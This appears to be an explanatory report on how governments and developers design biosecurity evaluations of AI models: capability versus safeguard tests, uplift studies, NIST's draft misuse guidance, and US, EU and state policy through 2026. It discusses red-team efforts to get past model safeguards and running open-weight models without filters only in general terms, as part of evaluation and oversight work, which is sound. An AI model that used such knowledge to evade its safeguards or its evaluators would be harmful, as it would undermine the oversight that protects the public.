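# The role of government in designing biosecurity evaluations of AI models

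## What biosecurity evaluations of AI models are and who carries them out

A biosecurity evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause biological harm, or whether the model's safeguards prevent this. The tests usually cover chemical weapons too. AI companies run them on their own models, and since 2023 the British and American governments have also had offices that work on them. The tests address a problem biologists call dual use, which means that knowledge used in medicine and teaching can, in rare cases, also be used in an attack. A model that explains how viruses infect cells is useful to a nursing student, for example. Nearly everyone who asks about the subject has an innocent reason, and the tests are concerned with the few who don't.

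Governments have an interest in the results of biosecurity evaluations and hold some of the information needed to carry them out. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidance for developers, notes that information about how a malicious actor might develop a chemical or biological weapon is often closely guarded, and that a company that builds AI models may not employ or have access to specialists who can judge it. The institute, now called CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards.

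In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues use "evaluation" to mean any technique that assesses what a model can do, especially what could cause harm. Their examples include multiple-choice questions, red-teaming (sessions in which people or other models try to draw out harmful behavior), and randomized trials in which some participants work with an AI model and others work without one.

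A benchmark is a narrower kind of evaluation, a fixed set of questions or tasks scored the same way for every model. Most benchmarks measure general ability, such as in mathematics or programming, and have no bearing on security. Some biosecurity evaluations are benchmarks, but others, such as trials with human participants, are not. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* treats automated benchmarking as one type of evaluation. A high score on a general biology benchmark shows that a model knows biology, but not whether it would be useful to someone planning harm.

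A biosecurity evaluation supplies one input to a full risk assessment, in which analysts estimate how likely harm is and how bad it would be. The U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that harm to the public tends to come at the end of a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. The others can require equipment, materials and difficult physical work. Analysts also need to consider whether anyone wants to cause the harm and how well existing controls restrict access to materials, which may affect the real danger more than anything a model can produce.

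An audit checks whether an organization developing AI models ran the tests it promised to run, reported the results accurately and acted on them. Auditors could do this without querying the model. A company with a dangerous model could pass an audit if it had followed its own rules.

### Capability tests and safeguard tests

Capability tests measure what a model can do with its protections reduced or removed, while safeguard tests check whether those protections work. The protections include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering questions and answers, and monitoring accounts for signs of misuse.

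The same model can look dangerous on a capability test and safe on a safeguard test, and both results can be right. A language model gets most of its knowledge from the text on which its developer first trains it. Refusal training comes later, and filters run outside the model. These measures mostly control what reaches the user and leave much of the underlying knowledge in place. For example, a version without refusal training or filters might correctly answer most of a set of expert-level questions on a hazardous subject, while the version meant for the public declines every one. The opposite also happens when a small, old model with no protections fails a safeguard test but has no useful hazardous knowledge to reveal.

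Evaluators want both results because they inform different decisions. A developer can use the capability result to judge how strong its safeguards need to be, and some developers set a threshold in advance, a result that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt to release. The capability result also helps in assessing what could happen if someone stole the model or the developer published its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring. The safeguard result goes out of date more easily because it applies to the product as the company serves it on the day of the test, and a change to a filter the following week can make it inaccurate.

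Confidence in safeguard tests has also been lower. In January 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote that safeguards were often brittle and that few techniques existed for judging whether they would be adequate under real-world conditions. A pass means that a particular group of testers, with the time and skill they had, did not get past the safeguards.

### Uplift and marginal risk

A correct answer from a model is much less worrying if the person asking could have found it in a library. Evaluators therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they already had.

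Suppose a cooking school wants to know whether an AI assistant helps beginners make a soufflé. It gives a hundred beginners cookbooks and internet access, and another hundred the same things plus the assistant. If 30 soufflés rise in the first group and 45 in the second, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The school could instead quiz the assistant about soufflés, which would be cheaper. But a score of nine correct answers in ten would not reveal the uplift, because the cookbooks contain most of the same answers.

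Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. In the cooking school, the risk might be burns. Some beginners would have burned themselves with just a cookbook, so the assistant's marginal risk includes only the additional burns. The number of additional burns across a whole town depends on facts the trial did not measure, such as how many households own an oven. If very few do, the assistant can give a large uplift and cause hardly any additional burns.

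In biosecurity, a model can provide uplift without adding much marginal risk, because the person it helps may still lack a laboratory, a material or years of practical skill. The U.S. AI Safety Institute limited its guidance to marginal risk and observed that malicious actors may already have tools that serve them better than an AI model would. Pannu and colleagues likewise ask how much risk a model adds beyond that from older technologies such as internet search engines.

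Much depends here on the baseline, and the definitions leave it open. "The resources they already had" could mean a library and a search engine, or it could mean those plus every AI model already on the market. On the second reading each new model may look like a small step up from the last, even after the distance from the library has become large. Official practice is still forming. In November 2026 NIST, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), asked for public comments on draft guidance about measuring uplift, with a deadline of February 22, 2027. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US government's current term for AI.)

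### Language models and biological AI models

So far "model" has mostly meant a general language model, the kind behind a chatbot, which learns from all kinds of text and replies in words. Biological AI models learn from biological data such as genetic sequences or protein structures, and they often produce similar data, such as a predicted structure or a proposed sequence. Interpreting that output usually requires training in biology, and using it requires a laboratory.

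Language models and biological AI models raise different concerns, which Melissa Hopkins describes in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security commentary on the Trump administration's 2025 AI strategy. Language models increase the number of people who could carry out an attack. With a model's help, a novice might manage what previously took an expert, though probably with a known disease agent against which medicine has some defense. Certain biological AI models could also increase the maximum harm an attack could do, by helping a capable user design something that existing countermeasures don't cover.

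A test that suits one kind of model can therefore be a poor test of the other. A trial with novices suits a language model, but it would probably show very little about a biological AI model, because the worry there is what a skilled person could newly achieve.

Most of the published evidence concerns language models. As of early 2025, Pannu and colleagues knew of no published third-party biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures, although more than 100 people, many of them academic developers of such models, had signed a voluntary commitment to evaluate their systems before release. The worry about a higher ceiling of harm was also mostly about future capabilities at that point. Pannu and colleagues gave examples of emerging "capabilities of concern", which are abilities singled out for testing because they could contribute to severe harm, and only one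 of these examples had been fully realized and scientifically validated. That count is nearly two years old, and the field changes quickly.

Size is an unreliable guide to which biological models deserve attention. The largest that Hopkins knew of in mid-2025 was Evo 2, released that February with 40 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It was smaller than the leading language models, but she argues that biological models may have more concerning biological abilities than larger language models because of the data they are trained on. She thought only a very small number of biological models merited government evaluation at the time.

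The two kinds of model are also becoming harder to separate, because language models can now operate biological ones. Pannu and colleagues describe efforts to add chatbot interfaces to open-source tools for designing proteins and other molecules, so that users can request in plain English tasks that once required specialist software skills. They also cite language models that have directed laboratory robots. The need for expertise used to limit who could get much out of a biological AI model, but language models supply that expertise. If the combination works well, more people will be able to use the tools with the higher ceiling, and evaluators who test each model separately could miss this effect. When Pannu and colleagues wrote, none of the small studies in the field had assessed how such combinations change the risk.

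### The people and institutions involved

Developers are the first to evaluate a model because they have it before anyone else. They know the most about its design and basic abilities, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges, and they control its initial release. The leading companies already run many biosecurity evaluations and describe them in system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models. They also have a financial stake in the results. Developers of biological AI models are more scattered and include many university laboratories, and Pannu and colleagues found no common industry approach to evaluating such models.

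Public testing bodies are government offices that test models or develop methods for doing so. The US body is CAISSI, which NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. CAISSI works through voluntary agreements with companies and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as its named priorities. Classified work is done elsewhere, and in October 2024 President Biden directed the Department of Defense to advance classified evaluations of what AI models could contribute to deliberate biological threats. The British counterpart to CAISSI is UK AISI, the AI Security Institute. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, and had no permanent director, according to ABC News' *Staff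 at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from early November.

Both bodies have changed their names, so older documents use the earlier names. The British government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025. In a letter to a parliamentary committee chair, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name better reflected its focus on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons. NIST launched the U.S. AI Safety Institute under an executive order of October 2023. On June 3, 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that it was converting the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies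 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Giella (2026) recounts in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. By early November, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Third-party evaluators are organizations, other than the developer or a government, that test models. The U.S. AI Safety Institute saw them as a complement to developers' own testing, a way to hold companies accountable and a source of future standards. Their independence is open to dispute. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. This is overstated, because two governments also test models. The concern about selection is stronger,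 because an evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to please its client.

Biosecurity experts in universities, health agencies and defense laboratories have spent years working out which kinds of life-science research pose serious risks and which findings are information hazards, meaning true information that could cause harm if spread. Pannu and colleagues want AI evaluators to draw on that experience, and some of this already happens. Jaspreet Pannu, a physician at Johns Hopkins and Stanford, provided the safety evaluation for Evo 2. When the British government renamed its institute, it announced that the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, as Silicon Republic reported in *UK's AI Safety Institute renamed to reflect new focus* (2025). The American arrangements also lean toward defense. NIST's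 list of partners for developing evaluation methods with CAISI includes the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. The list is not exhaustive, but it includes no health agency.

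## What a public agency can do, from convening experts to binding rules

Government's "role" in biosecurity evaluations can mean anything from inviting experts to a meeting to banning the release of an untested model. A developer can ignore some of these actions without consequence, but ignoring others means losing a contract or breaking the law.

### Six forms of government involvement

Convening experts is the lightest step an agency can take. It calls a meeting or publishes questions, and nobody has to answer. In October 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute published a request for information on AI models that analyze or generate chemical and biological data. It asked how developers assess and reduce the risk of misuse, and what changes when such models work together with other AI models. What an agency learns this way depends on whom it asks. A year earlier, President Biden's executive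 order on AI had called for AI experts and specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to advise on a report about biological risks from AI. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, asked whether life scientists from outside the weapons field would also have a say.

An agency can also publish voluntary guidance on what it considers good practice, such as the institute's draft guidance on misuse risk. Companies may follow all, some or none of it. Guidance can gain force later if a contract or law refers to it.

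Companies, public bodies and researchers negotiate a consensus standard in committee, whereas an agency writes its own guidance, perhaps after public comment. The nearest real example comes from DNA synthesis, the business of making DNA to order. In 2024 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 20688-2, a standard for makers of synthetic genes that includes screening orders for security risks. It obliges only the companies that adopt it, but it gives customers and inspectors a common text to hold those companies to.

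When an agency runs tests itself, the developer's main duty is to provide access, usually under a voluntary agreement. NIST made such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the testing and left out other leading developers.

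Purchasing and funding conditions bind anyone who wants government money. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA that the White House released on November 5, 2026. Everyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the sequence. NIST is responsible for writing the standards and test protocols. A privately funded laboratory can ignore the policy, but few suppliers will want to lose every federally funded customer. The policy applies to suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily to the developers of AI models that design sequences.

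The closest equivalent for AI systems themselves is a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, which directs national security agencies to ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". These terms are so broad that an agency could satisfy them without considering biology.

A binding rule applies to developers even if they want nothing from the government. Biden's order included one, which lasted less than fifteen months. It required companies training the most powerful models to notify the government and share their red-team safety test results, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25* reported at the time.

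### The US mandate from 2023 to 2025

The federal government began with voluntary promises from AI companies. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), published that September, announced that eight companies had joined an earlier group in committing to test their systems before release. Independent experts were to do part of the testing, and the companies named biosecurity as one of the risks.

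Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Besides the duty to report, the order directed NIST to write red-teaming standards that companies could adopt. The reporting duty started at 10^26 computing operations for most models, but at 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Evo 2, for example, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per letter), its training took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations, which is above the biological threshold and far below the general one.

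President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the reporting duty and the separate threshold for biological models. Most of the voluntary work continued, including the testing agreements, and the institute survived under a new name. Comments on the agency's request for information about chemical and biological models, part of its work under the order, had closed only seven weeks earlier.

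Six months later, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave that work a new basis. It put CAISI, as the center was then called, in charge of evaluating leading AI systems for national security risks, in partnership with their developers and with agencies that have expertise in areas such as chemical and biological weapons. It also recommended the funding condition on synthetic DNA that became policy in November 2026. AGORA's database entry *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) classifies the plan as applying primarily to the government and not to the private sector, and developers could still decline to work with CAISI.

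### Order 14409 covers hacking and leaves out biology

Federal policy tightened in 2026 because of cybersecurity. On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether their models are covered. If a model is covered, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and can help choose those partners.

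The order does not mention biological or chemical risks, and its choice of agencies also reflects its purpose. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are covered. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that a civilian body such as NIST does not make this decision. NIST has a consulting role in the wider process. The NSA therefore helps set the standard and then applies it, an arrangement that the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes because no outsider could catch errors.

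The framework that followed is harder to judge because the White House finished it in August but has kept the text private. Everything officials have disclosed about it concerns hacking. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, a Reuters report, describes voluntary tests of models' hacking capabilities. The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) also mentions only cyber benchmarks. The order covers only cyber capabilities, and the framework very probably does too, although the private text could mention biology.

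This leaves some models outside the framework regardless of their biological capabilities. A biological AI model that designs proteins but can't hack anything would not qualify on cyber grounds. At a meeting on August 4, the administration also told companies that it would not, for now, seek these tests for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, according to a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). Evo 2, an open-weight biological model, would fall outside on both counts. Large commercial language models may well qualify, and the order neither forbids nor requires officials to ask a few biology questions during the 30 days. CAISSI (the former CAISI) has its own agreements with developers, and those remain the natural route for biosecurity tests.

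Federal biosecurity rules mostly do not cover AI developers, and the federal order on AI developers does not address biology. The DNA policy is aimed at suppliers and buyers. A policy on high-risk life-science research, which the White House released in July 2026, covers some laboratory work that follows from computer-generated designs. But the Congressional Research Service notes that it does not prohibit purely computational research, including developing models that could design novel biological agents, unless a country or other entity of concern is involved.

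### The White House Accord and its deadlines

Trump and six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (Reuters lists SpaceX in place of xAI). The accord calls for four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A company should monitor its models' capabilities during training and deployment, including for biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should check it again. A board committee should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

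These measures are not law. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms in much the same way. The signatories accepted that writing the measures into law might eventually make sense.

The accord had no public timetable until December. Officials from the White House AI task force, which had adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), met the companies on December 3 and agreed on dates. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December 4 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, lists them. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those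 controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

The dates make the accord easier to check, since an outsider can find out in January whether a company has hired an auditor. The outsider would learn less about biosecurity evaluations, because an audit need not involve new tests. The published terms also don't include any test result that would require a company to act. In October, Raj Panjabi argued in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* (2026) that AI biosecurity needs more than voluntary safeguards and should have clear triggers for action before a crisis.

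### Binding duties in Europe and in two US states

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents. By default, this category includes any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The duties have applied since August 2, 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

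The Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories must always assess four kinds of risk, one of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and with some exceptions they commit to bringing in independent external evaluators. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, but those that refuse have the same duties and must convince the Commission in some other way that they meet them. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

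The code is voluntary in a narrower sense than the White House accord, because a company that leaves the code remains bound by the Act, while one that left the accord would have no federal duty to evaluate its models. Coverage is still incomplete. A specialized biological model may not count as general-purpose, and Evo 2 is below the computing threshold in any case.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with making a chemical or biological weapon. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of those assessments and describe how much third-party evaluators were involved. The law doesn't prescribe a particular test or a passing score. Its main effect on evaluations is to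 make companies disclose what they do and expose them to penalties if they don't follow their own frameworks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, takes a similar approach.

The Trump administration opposes the state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it found too burdensome, and the administration has considered using federal funding to press states not to enforce them. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute, and Congress has not passed a law that would.

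### Proposals in Congress

Congress has not enacted broad regulatory powers over AI, in biology or elsewhere. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the three major proposals under consideration in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

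The proposals differ in how closely they tie testing to release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so an evaluation would be much like a license test. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

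The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) is less ambitious but more specific about biology. It would have NIST establish standards and evaluation tools for AI, and the Congressional Research Service cites it as a proposal to guard against the unintended use of AI in developing chemical and biological threats. The bill would strengthen NIST's existing work and require less new administrative structure than a regulator would. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any of these bills that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

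### When a company can't easily say no

The label "voluntary" has been in doubt since before officials finished the framework under Order 14409. In July, Hess (2026) listed whether the framework was truly voluntary among the open questions in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. Legally, participation is voluntary. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement, so a developer that declines to take part breaks no rule. The Congressional Research Service warns that the framework will have gaps if major developers stay out.

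Others doubt that a large company could stay out. Ropes & Gray calls the order "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications" in the title of its analysis. In 高's report, Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, describes a system of "soft compliance" in which a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a national security risk.

The events of June 2026 support Ji. In mid-June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive, and the company took its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. At the end of June OpenAI, at the government's request, limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, with officials approving access case by case. But the framework did not exist yet. Commerce used its existing power over exports, which made the directive to Anthropic a binding order aimed at one company. OpenAI could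 in principle have refused the government's request, though it came about two weeks after Anthropic took its models offline.

Contracts are a weaker tool, at least on the public evidence. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A customer of that size could insist on almost any test. But Order 14409 does not make participation a condition of federal contracts, although a company might cooperate just to keep a good customer happy. If an agency did write the tests into its contracts, they would bind companies in proportion to how much they sell to the government and would not affect a university laboratory that gives its biological model away.

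A developer that stays out of the August framework loses early cooperation with the government. The framework is voluntary if that is all the developer loses, but if it also risks an export-control directive, the framework has a binding power behind it even though the text contains none. The Anthropic directive concerned a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so it is weaker evidence about biology. Still, a company that has had two models taken off the market is unlikely to feel entirely free to refuse when another office in the same department asks for access to run a biosecurity test.

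Pressure of this kind can produce results within weeks, while the EU took years to write its rules, but companies can't tell in advance what will trigger it. A developer that rejects the European code knows it will have to prove compliance to the Commission by other means. American developers had no comparable notice in June. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what criteria it used to evaluate models and on what basis it had restricted Anthropic's.

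## NIST's draft guidance on chemical and biological misuse

Most of the laws, orders and agreements that call for tests of AI models give little detail on how to run them. The fullest public guidance on biosecurity evaluations from a standards body is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). The U.S. AI Safety Institute published a first draft in July 2024 and a longer second draft on January 15, 2025, with a 16-page appendix on chemical and biological misuse. NIST has apparently not finalized the guidance.

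### Purpose and objectives

The U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote the guidance mainly for companies whose models people might deliberately misuse to harm public safety or national security. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and abusive sexual imagery, but not accidents. The guidance is voluntary, and the institute presents its recommended practices as examples that won't suit every developer. Companies can use other methods, ideally explaining why they work at least as well.

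The guidance has seven objectives. A developer should identify how people might misuse a planned model, plan how to manage those risks, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, watch for misuse afterward and disclose how it has done this. The institute lists 20 practices under these objectives, each with recommendations and a description of records that would show whether a developer had followed it. The records may be the most useful part for an outside auditor, who could ask to see them without running any tests.

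Biosecurity evaluations belong to the fourth objective, but they depend on the first. Before training starts, the developer forecasts what the model will be able to do, mainly by looking at similar models already in use, and works out who might misuse those abilities and how. The developer uses this forecast to help decide which tests are worth running. The institute recommends testing during training, after training and again once the model is part of a product. If safeguards can't reduce the risk enough, the developer should consider changing or delaying the release.

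The institute sets no threshold for acceptable risk and leaves each developer to apply its own "risk tolerance." Two companies could therefore follow the guidance, get the same test results and reach opposite decisions about release. The institute suggests leaving a margin of safety for what the tests may have missed, with a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain.

The guidance applies to marginal risk, so the assessment depends heavily on the choice of baseline. In the main text, the institute tells developers to compare a new model with the tools malicious actors already have, including existing AI models. In the appendix on chemical and biological misuse, its examples of current resources are the internet and biology software. The first baseline rises whenever a company releases a better model, so it would be better for developers to report results against both.

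### Developers know the model and government knows the threats

In Appendix D, which covers chemical and biological misuse, the U.S. AI Safety Institute divides the work of assessing risk. Developers and third-party evaluators assess what a model can do and how it might lower the barriers that now stop people from causing harm. Government agencies contribute what they know, some of it secret, about malicious actors, past incidents and emerging threats. They can also give companies threat profiles to test against, which describe who might misuse a model, what harmful task they might use it for, how they could use it and how harm would result.

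Neither developers nor the government can judge marginal risk well alone. The institute suggests that organizations rank scenarios by how severe the harm would be, how much the model adds to what the actor could already do, and how likely the model is to get the actor past a particular barrier. A developer can learn something about the barriers by testing its model. But what the model adds depends on the actor's existing skills and resources, which a software company probably doesn't know about but an intelligence agency may. For example, a group with trained scientists and a laboratory might gain little from a model that would help a beginner a lot.

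The institute considers detailed threat profiles necessary mainly for models that may extend what malicious actors can do. For the many other models, it thinks a comparison with existing models is usually enough. Most developers could therefore do without the government's secret information, but the few with the most capable models would depend on it.

In the main text, the institute also saw wider roles for government. Agencies can study sensitive risks in classified settings, enforce the law against misuse and support a community of third-party evaluators and auditors. They can also help society withstand misuse, which would reduce the danger from every model, including untested ones.

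Appendix D is vague about how the exchange between companies and government would work. It refers to "USG entities" (US government bodies) without assigning the work to a particular agency, and the institute left for future work the question of how public and private risk assessments could fit together. An agency might also consider a scenario urgent when the developer thinks its model is irrelevant to it. Because the guidance is voluntary, the developer would presumably make the final decision.

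According to a March presentation by NIST (2026), CAISI, the institute's successor, chairs a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which coordinates the government's side of the work. The task force's members include the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy and Defense, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, the government's main funder of medical research. CAISI acts as the central office for this testing, so a company doesn't have to work out for itself which agency knows about which threat.

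### Four types of test

The U.S. AI Safety Institute describes four common types of test for chemical and biological misuse. Automated benchmarks are the cheapest. They usually contain hundreds or thousands of multiple-choice or open-ended questions on a wide range of dual-use topics. Open-ended questions are closer to real conversations, and a model can't answer them by eliminating implausible options.

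Assistant task evaluations test whether a model can give practical guidance on a specific task, which may be a short query or a multi-step process. Graders use a rubric that covers technical accuracy, completeness and whether the guidance would work in practice, and they often give partial credit. The institute suggests checking these grades against trials with people where possible, because an answer that impresses an expert may be of little use to the person trying to follow it.

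In an expert assessment, specialists such as virologists and biodefense experts grade a model's answers or explore its abilities in open conversation. These assessments can reveal problems that nobody thought to include in a benchmark, but they are subjective, so the institute recommends a structured format and the same criteria for every model.

Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who don't. The institute distinguishes three kinds:

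- Studies of a single task that participants can do on a computer or online.
- Studies of a whole process from beginning to end, without physical work.
- Laboratory studies, in which participants do physical experiments subject to the usual safety rules.

Laboratory studies are the most comprehensive and most expensive. The institute considers uplift studies in general to be more reliable evidence about the real world than expert assessment, because they measure what people manage to do with a model's help.

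That reliability depends on the design. The participants' skills should match those of the actor in the threat profile, and the institute recommends testing those skills at the start instead of relying on participants' own descriptions. The two groups must not share information. The trial should have enough participants to rule out a worrying effect, since a very small trial can miss a large uplift. Laboratory studies should last long enough for several attempts at each task, because people tend to improve a lot after their first failures.

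The institute also advises paying particular attention to the best performers. If the cooking school's assistant turned three of its hundred beginners into excellent pastry chefs and did nothing for the other 97, the average would barely change. A report that gave only the average would leave out the most important result.

A developer doesn't have to run all four types on every model. The institute suggests starting with cheap tests, which can show that a model lacks dangerous abilities, and moving to more expensive and precise ones if the results are unclear or suggest a risk. It warns that a worrying score on a cheap benchmark may not hold up under more realistic conditions.

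All four types mainly measure capability. The guidance treats safeguard tests as a separate practice, in which a red team tries to get past a model's protections. The institute recommends choosing the team partly for its independence from the developer and comparing its expertise, time and resources with those of a realistic attacker. If the attacker would have more of these, the developer can compensate by making the team's job easier. Appendix D adds little about safeguard tests that is specific to biology or chemistry.

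It also leaves out biological AI models. The institute calls them an important potential source of risk, but notes that testing them typically requires other methods. Appendix D does suggest giving language models access to biology software and specialized models during tests, which covers part of the overlap between the two kinds of model. But it gives developers of protein-design models almost no guidance on how to test them. The institute had asked the public about such models only three months earlier, so it may have planned to cover them later.

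### How a test task relates to the real concern

Evaluators usually can't test the exact task that worries them, because that would be dangerous and often illegal. They test a substitute instead, and the value of the result depends on how closely the substitute resembles the real task. The U.S. AI Safety Institute distinguishes five ways a substitute can relate to the real task. The table illustrates them with a harmless example, in which an examiner wants to know whether a student pilot could land an airliner in a storm.

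| Relation to the real task | Meaning | What the student pilot would do |
|---|---|---|
| Close match | Essentially the same task | Land a real airliner in a storm |
| Safe proxy | A version with less danger that needs the same abilities | Land in a realistic flight simulator |
| Critical subtask | One important step of the task | Hold the plane steady in a simulated crosswind |
| Similar capabilities | A different task that uses similar skills | Land a glider on a short field |
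| Simpler task | A task that experts are confident is easier | Read the cockpit instruments |

The institute notes that weak performance on a subtask can be strong evidence that a model would do badly at the whole process, but good performance doesn't show that the model could help with the rest. When a test task is only distantly related to the real one, the institute would use the result only where a large error is acceptable, such as in setting a cautious upper limit on what a model can do.

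The institute considers close matches and safe proxies the most direct measures. For tasks that involve dangerous agents, it says safe proxies are typically more valuable than close matches. It ranks subtasks and tasks that need similar capabilities second.

By January 2025, the leading models often did as well as human experts on simpler tasks, so those tasks had already lost much of their value as tests. Models have improved a great deal since then, and few leading models are likely to fail an easy test now. This weakens the plan of starting with cheap tests. They can still rule out concerns about a small or old model, but for the most capable models they will mostly show that evaluators need to run the expensive tests.

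An evaluator who uses a substitute also has to show that it closely resembles the threat. The institute recommends asking scientific and national security experts to check the resemblance, writing down the assumptions behind it, and using several substitutes so that no conclusion depends on just one. Companies need the government's help here too, because only someone who knows the threat can judge how closely a substitute resembles it.

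A developer can also skip some of this work by comparing its model with one that others have already studied thoroughly. If laboratory trials have shown how much help an existing model gives, and the new model scores much lower on related questions, the developer can reasonably infer that the new model poses less risk. The institute sees this as especially useful for organizations with few resources. The comparison doesn't help with a model that scores higher than any model tested in laboratory trials.

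### What evaluators are asked to report

Readers can learn little from a test score unless they know how the evaluators got it. For question sets and assistant tasks, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests describing how the evaluators developed the questions and checked their quality, and how closely the questions reflect real work. When experts grade a model's answers, the report can give their backgrounds and the rubric they used. When experts take the test to provide a human baseline, it can also state how long they had for each question. Reports on uplift studies can include the sample size calculations, how the evaluators selected participants and kept the groups from sharing information, and how much time participants had.

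The institute also suggests listing the tools available to a model during the test. In joint pilot studies by the American and British institutes, models did better on some biological tasks when they had access to suitable software. A score without tools may therefore underestimate what a user could do with the same model and a few free programs. Users may also find better tools after release, so the institute advises considering this when interpreting results.

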